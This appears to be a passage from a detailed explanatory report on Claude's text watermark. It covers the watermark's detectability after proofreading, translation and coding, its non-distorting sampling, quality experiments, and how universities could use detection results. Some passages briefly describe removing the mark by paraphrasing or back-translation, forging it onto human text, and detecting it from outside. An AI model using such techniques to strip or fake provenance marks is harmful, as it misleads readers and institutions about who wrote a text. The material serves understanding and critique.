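The proofread letter supports Anthropic's claim that light corrections might be too few to register. Claude generates every word of the corrected letter again, including those it leaves unchanged. But the request to change only the mistakes makes the writer's own next word nearly certain, so the key has almost no effect on the choice of words. A z of 0.24 is indistinguishable from chance. Even if Claude used 30 layers and each were as strong as the first, which is impossible, z would be about 1.3, and roughly one unmarked text in ten scores that high. The estimate of 30 free choices is also generous, since a spelling mistake usually has only one correction.

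The copied words might raise z slightly, from 0.24 to about 0.54 if Claude were only 99% sure of each. But Claude would then miscopy about ten words in the letter, which few users would accept from a proofreader, so the copied words probably add much less.

But many people who say "proofread" want more than that. In the one-layer model, a text of 1,000 tokens reaches a z of 4 when Claude freely chooses about 500 of them. With three layers, about 330 are enough. Maya Sen, who asks AI to turn dictated transcripts into readable prose, could easily reach that number. Peter Harrell's copy edits might stay well below it if Claude only fixed errors. Neither of them could have worked this out from the help page. Anthropic correctly answered on 14 August that detection would depend on the length of the text and how heavily Claude had edited it, but it gave no numbers, so users still couldn't tell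 how much editing would make the watermark detectable.

Translation is less clear-cut than Anthropic's answer suggested. Claude does choose every word, but the original fixes the names, the numbers and most of the meaning, so many of those choices are narrow. If a quarter of the tokens are free, a translation needs about 4,100 tokens to reach a z-score of 4 with one layer and about 1,750 with three, so a translation of 1,000 tokens falls short in both cases. The target language may matter too. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) assumes that the room for a watermark depends on how much choice the grammar allows at each point, which differs between languages.

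*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) traces the first watermarks for machine-generated text to a 2011 method, which Google Translate presumably used to keep its own output out of later training data.

Under the model, code generally carries less watermark than prose, as Anthropic said. A program breaks if Claude swaps one command for another, so most of the signal in the table's example would come from the comments. Testing only the 100 free tokens would raise the one-layer z from 0.79 to 2.5, because the fixed code would no longer dilute the signal. Long comments or documentation written by Claude would have posed the most risk to Vladislav Rajtmajer, the Czech freelancer who feared trouble with his clients.

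The watermark is hard to detect in short texts for a different reason. The email in the table has the same share of free choices as the essay, but its z is less than half as high because z grows with the square root of the length. A text has to be four times as long for its z to double. This fits Anthropic's statement that detection works poorly on small samples, and it helps explain why the Code of Practice exempts very short texts.

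### What "non-distorting" means

Users who accepted that the watermark was invisible could still suspect that it made Claude choose worse words. SynthID-Text is mathematically guaranteed to avoid one form of this, because each token, averaged over all possible keys, keeps exactly the probability that the model gave it. Researchers call a watermark with this property non-distorting.

If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance of being chosen, half of all keys give both words the same score and leave those chances unchanged. A quarter give "grey" the higher score and raise its chance to 75%, and the remaining quarter give "overcast" the higher score and lower the chance of "grey" to 25%. Averaged over all keys, the chance of "grey" is still 50%.

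Feng and colleagues' formula shows why this works for any probabilities. One layer multiplies the probability of each token by 1 + g − q, where g is the token's score and q is the total probability of the tokens that score 1. Over all keys, g and q both average 0.5, so the multiplier averages 1. Each further layer uses fresh scores, so it leaves the average unchanged.

Anthropic wrote that the watermark would not push Claude to pick a word it wouldn't have considered anyway, and gave "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast", as an example. The method guarantees only that a word's chance of being picked stays the same on average across keys. Some keys make a rare word more likely to win the tournament. One layer can nearly double its chance, and several layers can raise it much further. Other keys make the word less likely to win, so "nubilous" should turn up about as rarely as before.

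The guarantee also depends on having exactly two candidates in each match. With three, a word with a 1% probability would come up about 1.24% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a second setting, which makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers quality somewhat. Anthropic has not said which setting Claude uses, but it wrote that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which fits only the non-distorting setting.

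The guarantee for single tokens averages over many keys, but a company that keeps one key gets the same scores whenever the same four tokens recur. If Claude repeated a phrase within a reply, the scores would favour the same next word each time, which can send a model into loops. Dathathri and colleagues therefore switch the watermark off when a run of four tokens recurs within a reply. This extends the guarantee from single tokens to whole replies.

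In this setting, the program discards its record of earlier runs once a reply is finished. If many people ask the same question, the key will therefore favour the same words in similar places across their replies, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the replies become somewhat less varied. Keeping the record for longer would reduce the problem but make the watermark harder to detect.

An outsider can use this regularity to detect a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test that sends a model many similar prompts and checks whether its word choices lean in a consistent direction. It reports that the test clearly detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B. Nobody could do this by reading a letter or an essay, so Anthropic's claim that readers cannot see the pattern still holds. But "invisible" is a better description of the watermark in a single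 text than in a model that anyone can query thousands of times.

### Why Gruber's description fits a different method

Gruber gave his readers another account of the watermark on 16 August, two days after Anthropic named SynthID-Text. He described lists of "green" and "red" words that change with every token and that only the key holder can reconstruct. He explained that the model becomes a little more likely to pick a green word.

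*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes this method. Ian Miers, the cryptographer who criticised Claude's watermark in August, co-wrote the paper. Before generating each token, the program marks part of the vocabulary as green and slightly raises the probability of choosing a token from that part. A detector then checks whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

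The detector uses a score of 1 in the same way as a place on the green list, but the two methods change the word probabilities differently. In a comparison of several watermarks, Feng and colleagues tested the green-list method with half the vocabulary on the green list and the weight of every green word multiplied by about 7.4. The table applies this setting, and one layer of the tournament, to a word that the model would choose 1% of the time when the only alternative has a probability of 99%.

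| Which words the key favours | Chance of the rare word, tournament | Chance of the rare word, green list |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 1% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| Only the rare word | 1.99% | 6.9% |
| Only the common word | 0.01% | 0.14% |
| Average over keys | 1% | 2.3% |

With the green list, the rare word appears more than twice as often as it would under the model's original probabilities. The boost greatly raises the rare word's probability when it is green, but it can barely raise the common word's, which is already close to certain. In the tournament, the gains and losses in each word's probability cancel out. A weaker boost would reduce the green list's distortion but also make the watermark harder to detect.

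Gruber's mistake is understandable. He recommended James Padolsey's interactive guide on declaude, *How AI text watermarking works*, which teaches the green list because it is the classic method and mentions that SynthID-Text achieves the same result with a tournament. Stellman (2026) later explained the two methods side by side in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

He was also partly right. For a given key and run of words, SynthID-Text makes some words more likely and others less. He could still object to that after learning about the tournament, because he wants the best word every time and doesn't accept that two synonyms are ever equal. But an unwatermarked Claude also picks between such words at random, so the watermark doesn't make the choice less careful, and over many sentences the mix of words should stay the same. Experiments can test whether people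 notice any difference in practice.

### Editing a text after Claude has written it

Anthropic wrote that light editing probably won't remove the watermark, while a complete rewrite will. Replacing one word gives the detector the wrong score for that word and, because of the four-token window, the wrong seed for up to four tokens after it, but it doesn't affect the rest of the text.

In *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much of a watermark can survive light editing. They built a document from extracts of a published report on a computer outage and three analyses written by a language model. They watermarked the analyses using a method close to Aaronson's, with a four-token window. The model then revised the analyses with the watermark switched off, changing at most 3% of the tokens. Of the 2,095 tokens in the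 revised analyses, 2,008 kept the watermark signal.

The effect of a few corrections therefore depends on who wrote the draft. If Claude makes thirty changes to a person's letter, the letter carries almost no watermark. Most of the watermark remains when a person makes thirty changes to a letter Claude wrote, so adding a personal touch to a finished Claude essay still leaves plenty of watermarked text for a detector to analyze.

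Documents that mix human and Claude text are harder to judge. People wrote more than half of the outage document, so a single average over the whole text would dilute the signal from Claude-like passages. Testing each passage separately avoids this, but someone who searches a long text for its most suspicious paragraph will often find a high score by chance. He et al. developed a correction for such searches, which gives a minimum share of watermarked tokens for any passage a reader picks.

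The window also matters for people who follow the advice to ask Claude for criticism and make the changes themselves. If Claude lists the errors in a draft, the words before each correction in its list usually differ from the words before it in the draft. Once the writer types in the correction, the detector computes a different seed, and the word scores no better than chance. If the writer copies a whole sentence from Claude's reply, most of its words still have the same words before them, so they retain their part of the watermark.

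## Does the watermark change the writing? Experiments and writers' objections

Anthropic published its explanation on 14 August to reassure users, but the explanation set off a second complaint. Several writers read that a secret key would influence Claude's choice of words and concluded that Anthropic was about to make Claude's prose worse. They had only a description to go on, because no public Claude model was producing watermarked text yet. But Google had used the same method in Gemini since 2024, so anyone who read Gemini's answers had been reading watermarked prose for nearly two years.

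### The writers' case

John Gruber made the fullest case against the watermark in his essay of 16 August on Daring Fireball. He compared "He leaped at the chance" with "He jumped at the opportunity" and argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He wants a language model to choose the most precise word every time. He accepts that a model has to work quickly and cheaply, because speed and cost matter to him as a user. But a watermark doesn't benefit him, and he finds it unacceptable to sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or quality for one. M.G. Siegler, on his site Spyglass, called the plan "subversion at scale" and thought it was worse if nobody noticed.

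The journalism academic Jeff Jarvis accused Anthropic of devaluing writing. "Anthropic declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless," he wrote, in a line quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*. The article also objected to Anthropic's example of "grey" and "overcast", arguing that the words are sometimes interchangeable but a writer can have any number of reasons to prefer one. Anthropic insisted on exact output for code but called different words in a sentence "equally good", which the article took as a sign of how little the company thinks about writing.

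Partway through the article, its author realised that the real problem was AI-generated text itself. The author hardly cared which version of a sentence Claude produced, but still resented that people at large technology companies seemed to think word choice unimportant. No test of Claude's output could answer that complaint, because it is about Anthropic's attitude.

Gruber's claim about quality can be tested. On 17 August he added to it in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026). Anthropic had said that code carries less watermark because it often has to be exact. Gruber argued that good prose is just as exact, and that sloppy prose works only because people are better than computers at making sense of it.

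The comparison with code does little to support his argument. If the right word in a sentence were as predictable for Claude as most tokens in a program are, the key would have almost no effect on prose either.

### A random choice with or without the key

Two of Gruber's friends replied to him on 17 August. Daniel Jalkut, in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, argued that a model has no "one true token" for the watermark to displace. He reasoned that every candidate is an acceptable output, so switching between them is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. Moren, in *LLMs aren’t writing*, argued that if a correct word existed, the model should produce it every time, but it doesn't. He wondered why anyone who cares so much about words would have a machine generate them.

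Gruber, the best-known critic of the watermark's effect on prose, answered that he reads AI text every day and wants it to be clear and pleasant to read. He doesn't use AI to write even his emails, "let alone a single sentence of my work", so he had no AI writing of his own to hide. He also said he would object even if quality didn't suffer, because the companies apply the mark secretly and outsiders can't check for it without the key.

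He knew that models choose words at random, and he agreed that prose gets worse if a model always takes its top-ranked word. But he believed the watermark must make the text at least slightly worse, because its randomness, unlike the ordinary kind, serves a purpose other than improving the text.

But the purpose of a random number doesn't affect which words it selects. Gruber's conclusion would follow if the watermark changed how often each word comes up on average, as the green-list method he described does, but SynthID-Text doesn't change this in its non-distorting setting.

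A watermarked sentence should therefore be compared with another random attempt by the same model; comparing it with the sentence a careful writer would have chosen is misleading. 404 Media looked at two answers from Google's research, one watermarked and one not, and asked why one used "respiratory failure" and the other "cessation of breathing". An editor might well insist on one of these phrases. But 404 Media conceded that both answers were produced using a random number generator, and an unwatermarked model that answered twice could have produced each phrase once.

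Gruber also thought that if watermarking didn't reduce quality, the companies would show examples. Google had done so in 2024, when it published the answers and human ratings from a study.

### Google's live test and rater study

Anthropic cited two experiments by Dathathri and colleagues. In the first, Google sent a random share of Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. The researchers compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within the range of chance.

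Each rate is a share of all the thumbs users gave, so the two add up to 100% and the second gives almost no extra information. The 20 million figure counts responses, and users rate only some of them. Suppose they rated 1% of the responses and 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Each version would then have about 100,000 ratings, and chance alone could put their thumbs-up rates 0.35 percentage points apart. A test of that size would detect a watermark that spoiled one answer in a hundred but could miss one that spoiled one in a thousand.

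Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a coarse measure of style, as 404 Media complained. Someone who asks Gemini how to descale a kettle will probably rate the answer on whether it works. Hardly anyone would click thumbs-down because the model wrote "overcast" where "grey" would have had a better rhythm.

The second experiment was a better test of style. Dathathri and colleagues had raters compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B side by side. The answers covered 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that need an explanation of several sentences. The raters judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They had no significant preference on any of these measures, whether or not the researchers counted ties.

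The raters saw both versions at once, so they were more likely than Gemini's users to notice a clumsy word. But they read explanations, and the result may not carry over to short stories or speeches written with Claude.

An average can also hide harm to particular texts. The theory predicts such harm, since some keys will favour the worse of two words in a given sentence. But other keys will favour the better one, and a model without a watermark can also pick the worse word by chance, so the watermark doesn't make a poor sentence more likely.

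*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) adds that Google ran the live test itself, published only totals, and used a setting that is mathematically guaranteed to preserve the quality of single answers. The live test is therefore most useful as a check on Google's software. For instance, it could have exposed a faulty version that sent Gemini into loops, which a mathematical proof could not.

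### What Anthropic published about Claude

Anthropic reported its own results for Claude in one sentence, saying it had seen no impact in internal testing on "the content, level of creativity, or readability of Claude's text". It did not say in the post how many texts it tested, who judged them or how it measured creativity, and it included no examples. Creativity is the most interesting of the three, because Google's raters had not judged it separately.

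Anthropic could easily settle much of this by publishing answers to the same prompts with the watermark on and off. Nemecek and colleagues call for companies to release these matched outputs, and note that producing them takes only a configuration setting. Outsiders can't produce them because users can't switch the watermark off.

The December deadline made a rough before-and-after comparison possible. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote without a watermark in mid-November and with one by 3 December, so anyone who saved its earlier answers can give it the same prompts again and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if Anthropic changed nothing else in the meantime.

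### Tests of prose in 2026

Nemecek and colleagues had no access to Claude, so they tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distorting setting, on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it from the same seed (the number that starts the random number generator), and once without it from a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary attempts differ, which is the comparison Gruber's argument calls for.

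The watermark changed the text no more than a new seed did. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, fell by 0.3% on both models, while on Llama the change of seed alone raised it by 1.5%. A language model also compared pairs of answers that weren't labeled as watermarked or not. It rated most pairs as ties, and the watermarked answers had win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%. Because the judge was a model, this result doesn't show what a demanding human reader would notice.

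In *TextSeal*, Meta's researchers did use people to test Meta's own watermark, which is also non-distorting but picks tokens by a method closer to Aaronson's. Three annotators compared each of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. All had postgraduate education, native fluency and at least two years' experience. That partly answers 404 Media's objection that the wrong people were judging quality, though the annotators weren't necessarily writers or editors.

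The annotators' majority verdict was a tie for 79% of the pairs. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the other in 620. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. Overall, the difference was very probably between 0.6 percentage points against the watermark and 1.4 in its favour, well inside the five-point limit they had set. When they tested each language separately, four of the five passed and Arabic narrowly failed.

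English was the only language in which the unwatermarked answers won more often, by 146 to 124, a gap that could be due to chance. English still deserves the most attention, because the translator Kirk McElhearn suggested to Gruber that it has more near-synonyms than other languages. He pointed out that French would render both of Gruber's example sentences as "Il a sauté sur l'occasion". If he is right, English has more interchangeable words for watermarking to use.

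*Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, by Goedecke, describes an online quiz, open to anyone, that asked people to spot watermarked text. Each of its ten questions showed three answers from an open model, one of them watermarked with SynthID-Text. Guessing would give an average score of 3.33. In the first round, 278 people averaged 3.92, but the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so people who always clicked A scored six. Goedecke reshuffled the answers, and after about 4,700 responses the average was 3.44.

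That is slightly better than guessing, and with so many responses it is unlikely to be luck. But always choosing A earned four points, so if about one person in six did that and everyone else guessed, the average would be 3.44. The quiz was informal and anyone could have tampered with the scores, but it suggests that readers who are looking for the watermark can't find it.

The results are worse for watermarks that do change word probabilities. *MC²Mark* (2026) compared translations using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Text without a watermark scored 20.2, and text with the non-distorting watermark BiMark scored 20.3. Text with MPAC, a method that boosts favoured words, scored 19.0 at the stronger of its two settings. Gruber's worry about quality would have been better founded if Anthropic had chosen a method like MPAC.

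Fiction is the largest gap in this evidence, since the big human studies used questions that call for explanations. A story allows more choice of words, so the key would influence more of them. The guarantee for each word holds regardless of how much choice there is, but a large blind test with novelists or editors would convince people who share Gruber's doubts more than a proof would.

### Reasoning and code

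In reasoning and code, a test can show whether an answer is right, so these results depend less on taste. *TextSeal* reports an average score of 70.6% both with and without the watermark, using the open model Qwen 3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, code, general knowledge and common sense. The watermarked model scored slightly higher in mathematics (72.3% against 71.7%) but lower in code. Nemecek and colleagues also found a drop in code on one of their two models.

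| Coding test | Model | Passed without watermark | Passed with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues, 364 problems | Gemma-2-9B | 61.4% | 61.8% |
| Nemecek and colleagues, 364 problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 60.7% |
| *TextSeal*, HumanEval | Qwen 3.5-27B | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| *TextSeal*, MBPP | Qwen 3.5-27B | 50.2% | 49.2% |

The drop on HumanEval is six of its 164 problems. The programs that failed only with the watermark were missing a line that loads a standard Python component. Meta's researchers attribute the drop to noise because, when they repeated some of the benchmarks with other seeds and keys, the scores varied by as much as the original differences.

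The loss on Llama is harder to dismiss because it is larger than chance would normally produce, and changing the seed had no comparable effect. A non-distorting watermark should not lower average performance over many keys, but results from a fixed set of keys can fall above or below that average. Repeating the test with new keys would show whether the loss persists.

Even at face value, a three-point drop on one small model doesn't show that watermarking inevitably ruins code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples that Nemecek and colleagues generated were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. This supports Anthropic's expectation that the effect on code would be negligible, though a developer whose program fails because of a missing line might disagree.

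The watermark itself adds no tokens, but it could still lead a model to write more. In Meta's multilingual test, the model used about 16% more reasoning tokens with the TextSeal watermark, while its answers stayed almost the same length. The researchers attributed the increase to chance. But reasoning was longer in all five languages, so the effect would be worth checking on other models and with SynthID-Text.

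### Answers that resemble each other

The experiments with human judges don't fully answer the objection. They compared single answers, but Keyvan (2026) pointed out in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* that people often ask for several. Google's researchers acknowledge that repeated answers to one prompt become more alike when the watermark uses a single key.

This can happen even though every word keeps its average probability. Suppose the last four tokens of two answers are the same, and the model is evenly split between "grey" and "overcast" for the next word. Without a watermark, the answers agree on that word half the time. With one tournament layer, half of all keys leave the odds even and the other half shift them to 75–25. Two draws at 75–25 agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so the average across all keys is 56.25%.

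The chance of agreement rises to about 65% with three layers, and to at least 89% with the 30 layers that Dathathri and colleagues typically used.

Once two answers differ, their four-token windows differ too, so the key gives each answer different scores. The resemblance should therefore be strongest at the beginning, when both answers follow the same prompt. A small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, which Keyvan describes, fits this pattern. Turrado asked an open model with SynthID-Text to describe a memorable trip to a coastal town five times, and four of the answers opened in nearly the same way. The unwatermarked model's openings varied more. Five answers to one prompt are too few to measure the effect, and its size in Claude depends on the number of layers, which Anthropic hasn't published.

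Keyvan quotes a warning in the supplement to Google's paper that the loss of variety could hurt systems that generate many answers and keep the best one, because they would have fewer distinct answers to choose from. He adds that it can also mislead people who repeat a question to check whether a model's answer is reliable. If a model gives two dates for a battle similar probabilities, its unwatermarked answers will soon disagree. Watermarked answers that lead up to the date in the same words will mostly give the same date, which can make it look more reliable than it is.

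Keyvan concluded that Gruber was right to doubt Anthropic's promise about quality. Gruber was right in a narrower sense than he meant, since the tests don't show that Claude will choose worse words within a reply. The person most likely to notice a difference is a writer who dislikes Claude's ending for a story, presses the retry button and gets a similar one. Asking for a different ending in a new message should work better, because the rejected version is then part of the conversation and Claude can avoid it.

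## What an employer or university could learn from the detector

Many users who protested in August imagined a client, a manager or a lecturer pasting their text into Anthropic's detector. By November 2026, universities could apply to use the detector, but most employers and clients could not.

### Who can run it

Anthropic's first wording suggested wider access. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quoted the company as "working to enable users and other third parties to detect" Claude's marks. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) copied the help page on 11 August. The copy shows that Anthropic was describing a plan and expected to update it. On 14 August, Anthropic told readers who wanted to check a text that it would soon offer a detection API, a service that other software can call. Nemecek and colleagues took this to mean a public API.

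The detector opened to a smaller group. Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026) relayed the news from the technology site The Decoder on 2 September, so Anthropic must have announced the restriction between 14 August and that date, around the time the first watermarked models came out. By 10 November, Anthropic listed the eligible groups as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and companies that had to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. The list was the same on 13 November.

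An employer who wants to know whether Claude wrote an applicant's cover letter fits none of these categories, and neither does a client who suspects a freelancer like Vladislav Rajtmajer. Some employers could still get access to the detector. A newspaper qualifies as a media organisation and could test a contributor's article. A company with permission to check its own Claude output might decide that a report written on a company account counts as its own output.

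The list may also grow, since Anthropic plans to expand access. A watermark lasts as long as the text's wording does, so an employer who gains access in two years could test a report written today. Users who worried about that had reason to object despite the current restrictions.

Anyone can check a file for Claude's label with the free tool on Anthropic's page *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but the tool doesn't check text. Mark Bassett, who directs academic integrity at Charles Sturt University in Australia, writes in *Does 'AI-watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?* (2026) that Claude also labels Word and PowerPoint files, though Anthropic's own examples are image formats. If he's right, a lecturer could catch a student who hands in the file exactly as Claude made it. Pasting the text into a new document leaves the label behind.

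Anthropic's competitors give universities less. OpenAI extended its watermark to text on 5 October, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and only ChatGPT users in the EU get the watermark automatically. OpenAI opens its text detector to research and academic institutions that study provenance or the reliability of detection, so a university office investigating a student would probably not qualify. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* is for journalists and verification professionals and covers images, audio and video. Opace, a British digital agency, found on 30 October that Google had no public tool for checking text.

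### What a result means

A positive result is evidence that Claude chose some of the wording. Anthropic describes it as "not fully conclusive", because Claude may have proofread, translated or summarised someone else's work, and because people may have changed the text afterwards. If Claude only adds headings or converts a file without regenerating the sentences, there may be no watermark, according to the United Nations University analysis.

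Bergmann (2026) suggests in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that the strength of the watermark might show how much Claude contributed. That would be difficult, because the score also depends on how much choice of wording the text allowed. A technical report that Claude wrote from start to finish could score no higher than a lively essay that it half wrote. OpenAI warns that its detector cannot show how much a model was involved.

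A text can test positive when its author never used Claude. The United Nations University analysis cites researchers at ETH Zurich who sent a watermarked model many queries, learned enough of its pattern to imitate it, and forged the mark onto human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for less than $50. They presented this work in 2024, before Google published SynthID-Text, but *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites later research that extended such attacks to Google's method. Tamim and Khan add that a model trained on another model's output can inherit traces of its watermark. Neither is likely to explain a flagged term paper, but a university could struggle to rule them out if a student raised them.

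A negative result is weaker evidence. The author may have used ChatGPT, an open model or a Claude model that did not yet have the watermark. The text may be too short, or someone may have reworded it. Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, notes that in experiments, paraphrasing a text or translating it into another language and back made SynthID-Text harder to detect. So a student who wrote every word herself can't use a negative result to prove it.

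### Published error rates

Whoever runs the detector has to decide what score counts as a positive. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog Blopig, explains that this threshold depends on the rate of false positives one is willing to accept. A higher threshold flags fewer people who never used Claude but misses more watermarked texts.

Anthropic has not published the detector's threshold or error rates. The closest measurements come from Nemecek and colleagues' tests of SynthID-Text on small open models. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, they detected 39% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, their detector did little better than chance.

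OpenAI's figures are useful because the company runs a watermark on a commercial chatbot. It tested its method, textGrain, on answers to 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At a 1% false positive rate, detection ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, so English scored no higher than 69.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages below 60%, which raised detection rates in those languages. OpenAI says textGrain detects a similar or higher share of texts than SynthID-Text, so there is little reason to expect Claude's detector to catch nearly everything at ordinary lengths.

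Tamim and Khan got much worse results with an open-source version of SynthID-Text. Their detector recognised only 6 of 30 unedited watermarked texts and classed the other 24 as uncertain. It also flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that another model had paraphrased without a watermark, a false positive rate of 5.4%. These errors reflect a badly chosen threshold more than a flaw in the method, because a score near 0.5 can mean different things in texts of different lengths. Tamim and Khan cite a larger test in which SynthID-Text detected 99.8% of unedited texts. An error rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

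The one-layer model from the section on how the method works can fill in some of the gaps. For text in which half the tokens are even choices between two words, it predicts 57% detection at 400 tokens and 29% at 200, with a 1% false positive rate. The first figure matches what Nemecek and colleagues measured, and the second is somewhat too low. The table applies the model to the kinds of text that worried users, using the same assumed shares of free choices as before. The table is an illustration and doesn't estimate the performance of Claude's detector.

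| Text | Tokens | Chance of a flag at 1% false positives | Chance of a flag at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread letter | 1,000 | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Code with comments | 1,000 | 6% | 0.2% |
| Short email | 150 | 21% | 1% |
| Translation | 1,000 | 36% | 4% |
| New essay | 1,000 | 95% | 59% |
| Longer new essay | 2,000 | Over 99% | 97% |

The first row is reassuring for Peter Harrell, who feared that a copy edit would mark his writing as AI. If Claude corrects only the errors in a letter, the letter has about a 2% chance of being flagged, compared with 1% if Claude wasn't used. A student who hands in a long essay written by Claude is much more likely to be caught. An essay of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, contains enough evidence that a university could use the strict threshold and still catch nearly all such essays, provided nobody had reworded them.

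### A thousand essays

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays. Claude drafted 100 of them. Students drafted another 100 themselves and then had Claude rewrite or translate them. The remaining 800 have nothing to do with Claude. If the detector catches 90% of the text that Claude drafted, rewrote or translated, and has a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 188 essays:

- 90 essays that Claude drafted
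- 90 essays that students drafted and Claude rewrote or translated
- 8 essays that Claude had no part in

In this invented example, Claude drafted only 48% of the flagged essays, so a lecturer who treats every flag as proof that Claude wrote the essay would be wrong slightly more often than right. Only 8 of the 98 wrong conclusions come from false positives. The other 90 involve students who used Claude for something other than drafting.

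| Assumption | Essays flagged | Drafted by Claude | Rewritten or translated by Claude | No Claude | Share drafted by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 188 | 90 | 90 | 8 | 48% |
| Only 0.01% false positives | 180 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 50% |
| Only 57% detection | 122 | 57 | 57 | 8 | 47% |
| Detector catches only 36% of rewritten or translated essays | 134 | 90 | 36 | 8 | 67% |
| Error rates from Tamim and Khan | 83 | 20 | 20 | 43 | 24% |

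Removing almost all the false positives raises the share only from 48% to 50%. A better detector can't do much about the main problem, because it would still find the same wording in both groups of Claude-assisted essays.

If a university bans students from using Claude to rewrite or translate their work, 180 of the 188 flagged essays (96%) break the rules. If it allows this, more than half of the flagged students have done nothing wrong.

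In the original example, the detector misses 10 of the essays that Claude drafted. They are hard to find among the 812 it doesn't flag, and so are any essays written by other models, of which there could be many. Bassett cites a 2026 British survey in which 94% of undergraduates said they used AI in their assessments, though that includes every kind of help, even help the university allows.

False positives matter more when few people use Claude. If an employer with access tested 1,000 reports, of which Claude had drafted 10 and rewritten another 10, the detector would flag about 28. Roughly 10 of those would come from people who had not used Claude. False positives may also cluster. A passage that a whole class quotes gets the same scores every time under one key, so a quotation that happens to score high raises everyone's result.

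### What universities and lawyers advised

Educators who wrote about Claude's watermark mostly treated a positive result as a reason to talk to a student. akesha's newsletter post *A watermark is not proof* argues that a positive result alone should not lead to an allegation, a lower grade or a penalty. A teacher can learn more from a statement such as "I used Claude to translate my outline, then rewrote the English myself" than from a detector. The post also warns that multilingual and disabled students, who may rely on permitted help, could be flagged disproportionately often, while students who know how to reword AI text go undetected. Teaching with Machines, another newsletter for educators, predicts disputes and appeals if universities treat the signal as proof.

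Existing university rules on AI text classifiers are much the same. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* strongly advises instructors against relying on a detector alone. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* tells staff not to make allegations in a preliminary conversation, where they may ask for drafts and notes and discuss how well the student understands the topic.

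Other universities have stricter rules that could keep them from using Claude's detector even if Anthropic gave them access. The University of Glasgow doesn't use AI detection tools and tells staff not to upload student work to them or to other external systems, so sending an essay to Anthropic would seem to break its rules. The University of Texas at Austin's *AI Detection Software Guidance* bars staff from using third-party software to evaluate student work unless the university has a contract or purchase order for it.

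The University of Cambridge's *Generative AI and Assessment* advises against relying on detection software because nobody has proved it accurate and it provides no evidence for an investigation. A watermark could partly answer that objection, since it offers a statistical test for text from one company's model. But a university would need to know the detector's error rates, which Anthropic hasn't published.

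A correct result can also get a student into trouble where AI is allowed. The British law firm Doyle Clayton warns in *AI and Academic Misconduct* that failing to declare permitted AI use can still count as misconduct. A student whose essay Claude has translated is probably best protected by declaring the translation at the start. Under guidance reported by Library Learning Space in 2026, universities should weigh detection software against other evidence and consider whether a disability or a different first language has influenced their suspicions or the student's understanding of the rules.

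Courts may be harder to convince than a university panel. Tamim and Khan compared three watermarking methods with the five Daubert factors, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. No method satisfied more than two. The critical weakness was the known error rate, which varied greatly with the setup. Their tests did not include Claude's detector, but a lawyer could raise the same objection to it as long as Anthropic does not publish its error rates.

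An accused person would also have trouble checking the result. A university can apply for the detector, but a student or employee can't apply as an individual, and nobody else has the key. Earp mentions the philosopher Räz's related concern that commercial detection could give AI companies too much power over disputes about authorship. If a student denies using Claude, the company that sells Claude would supply the main evidence.

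Employers got less specific advice. Barnes & Thornburg recommended five practical steps that deal with what a company publishes and with its chatbots and files, but none involves testing employees' writing. In *Claude AI watermarking is not definitive evidence, say SA experts*, Malinga (2026) reports that South African experts warned the watermark could lead to false claims about authorship. According to the United Nations University analysis, a professor or hiring manager is unlikely to read Anthropic's caveats before acting on a result. That is a fair worry, though hiring managers would first need access to the detector.

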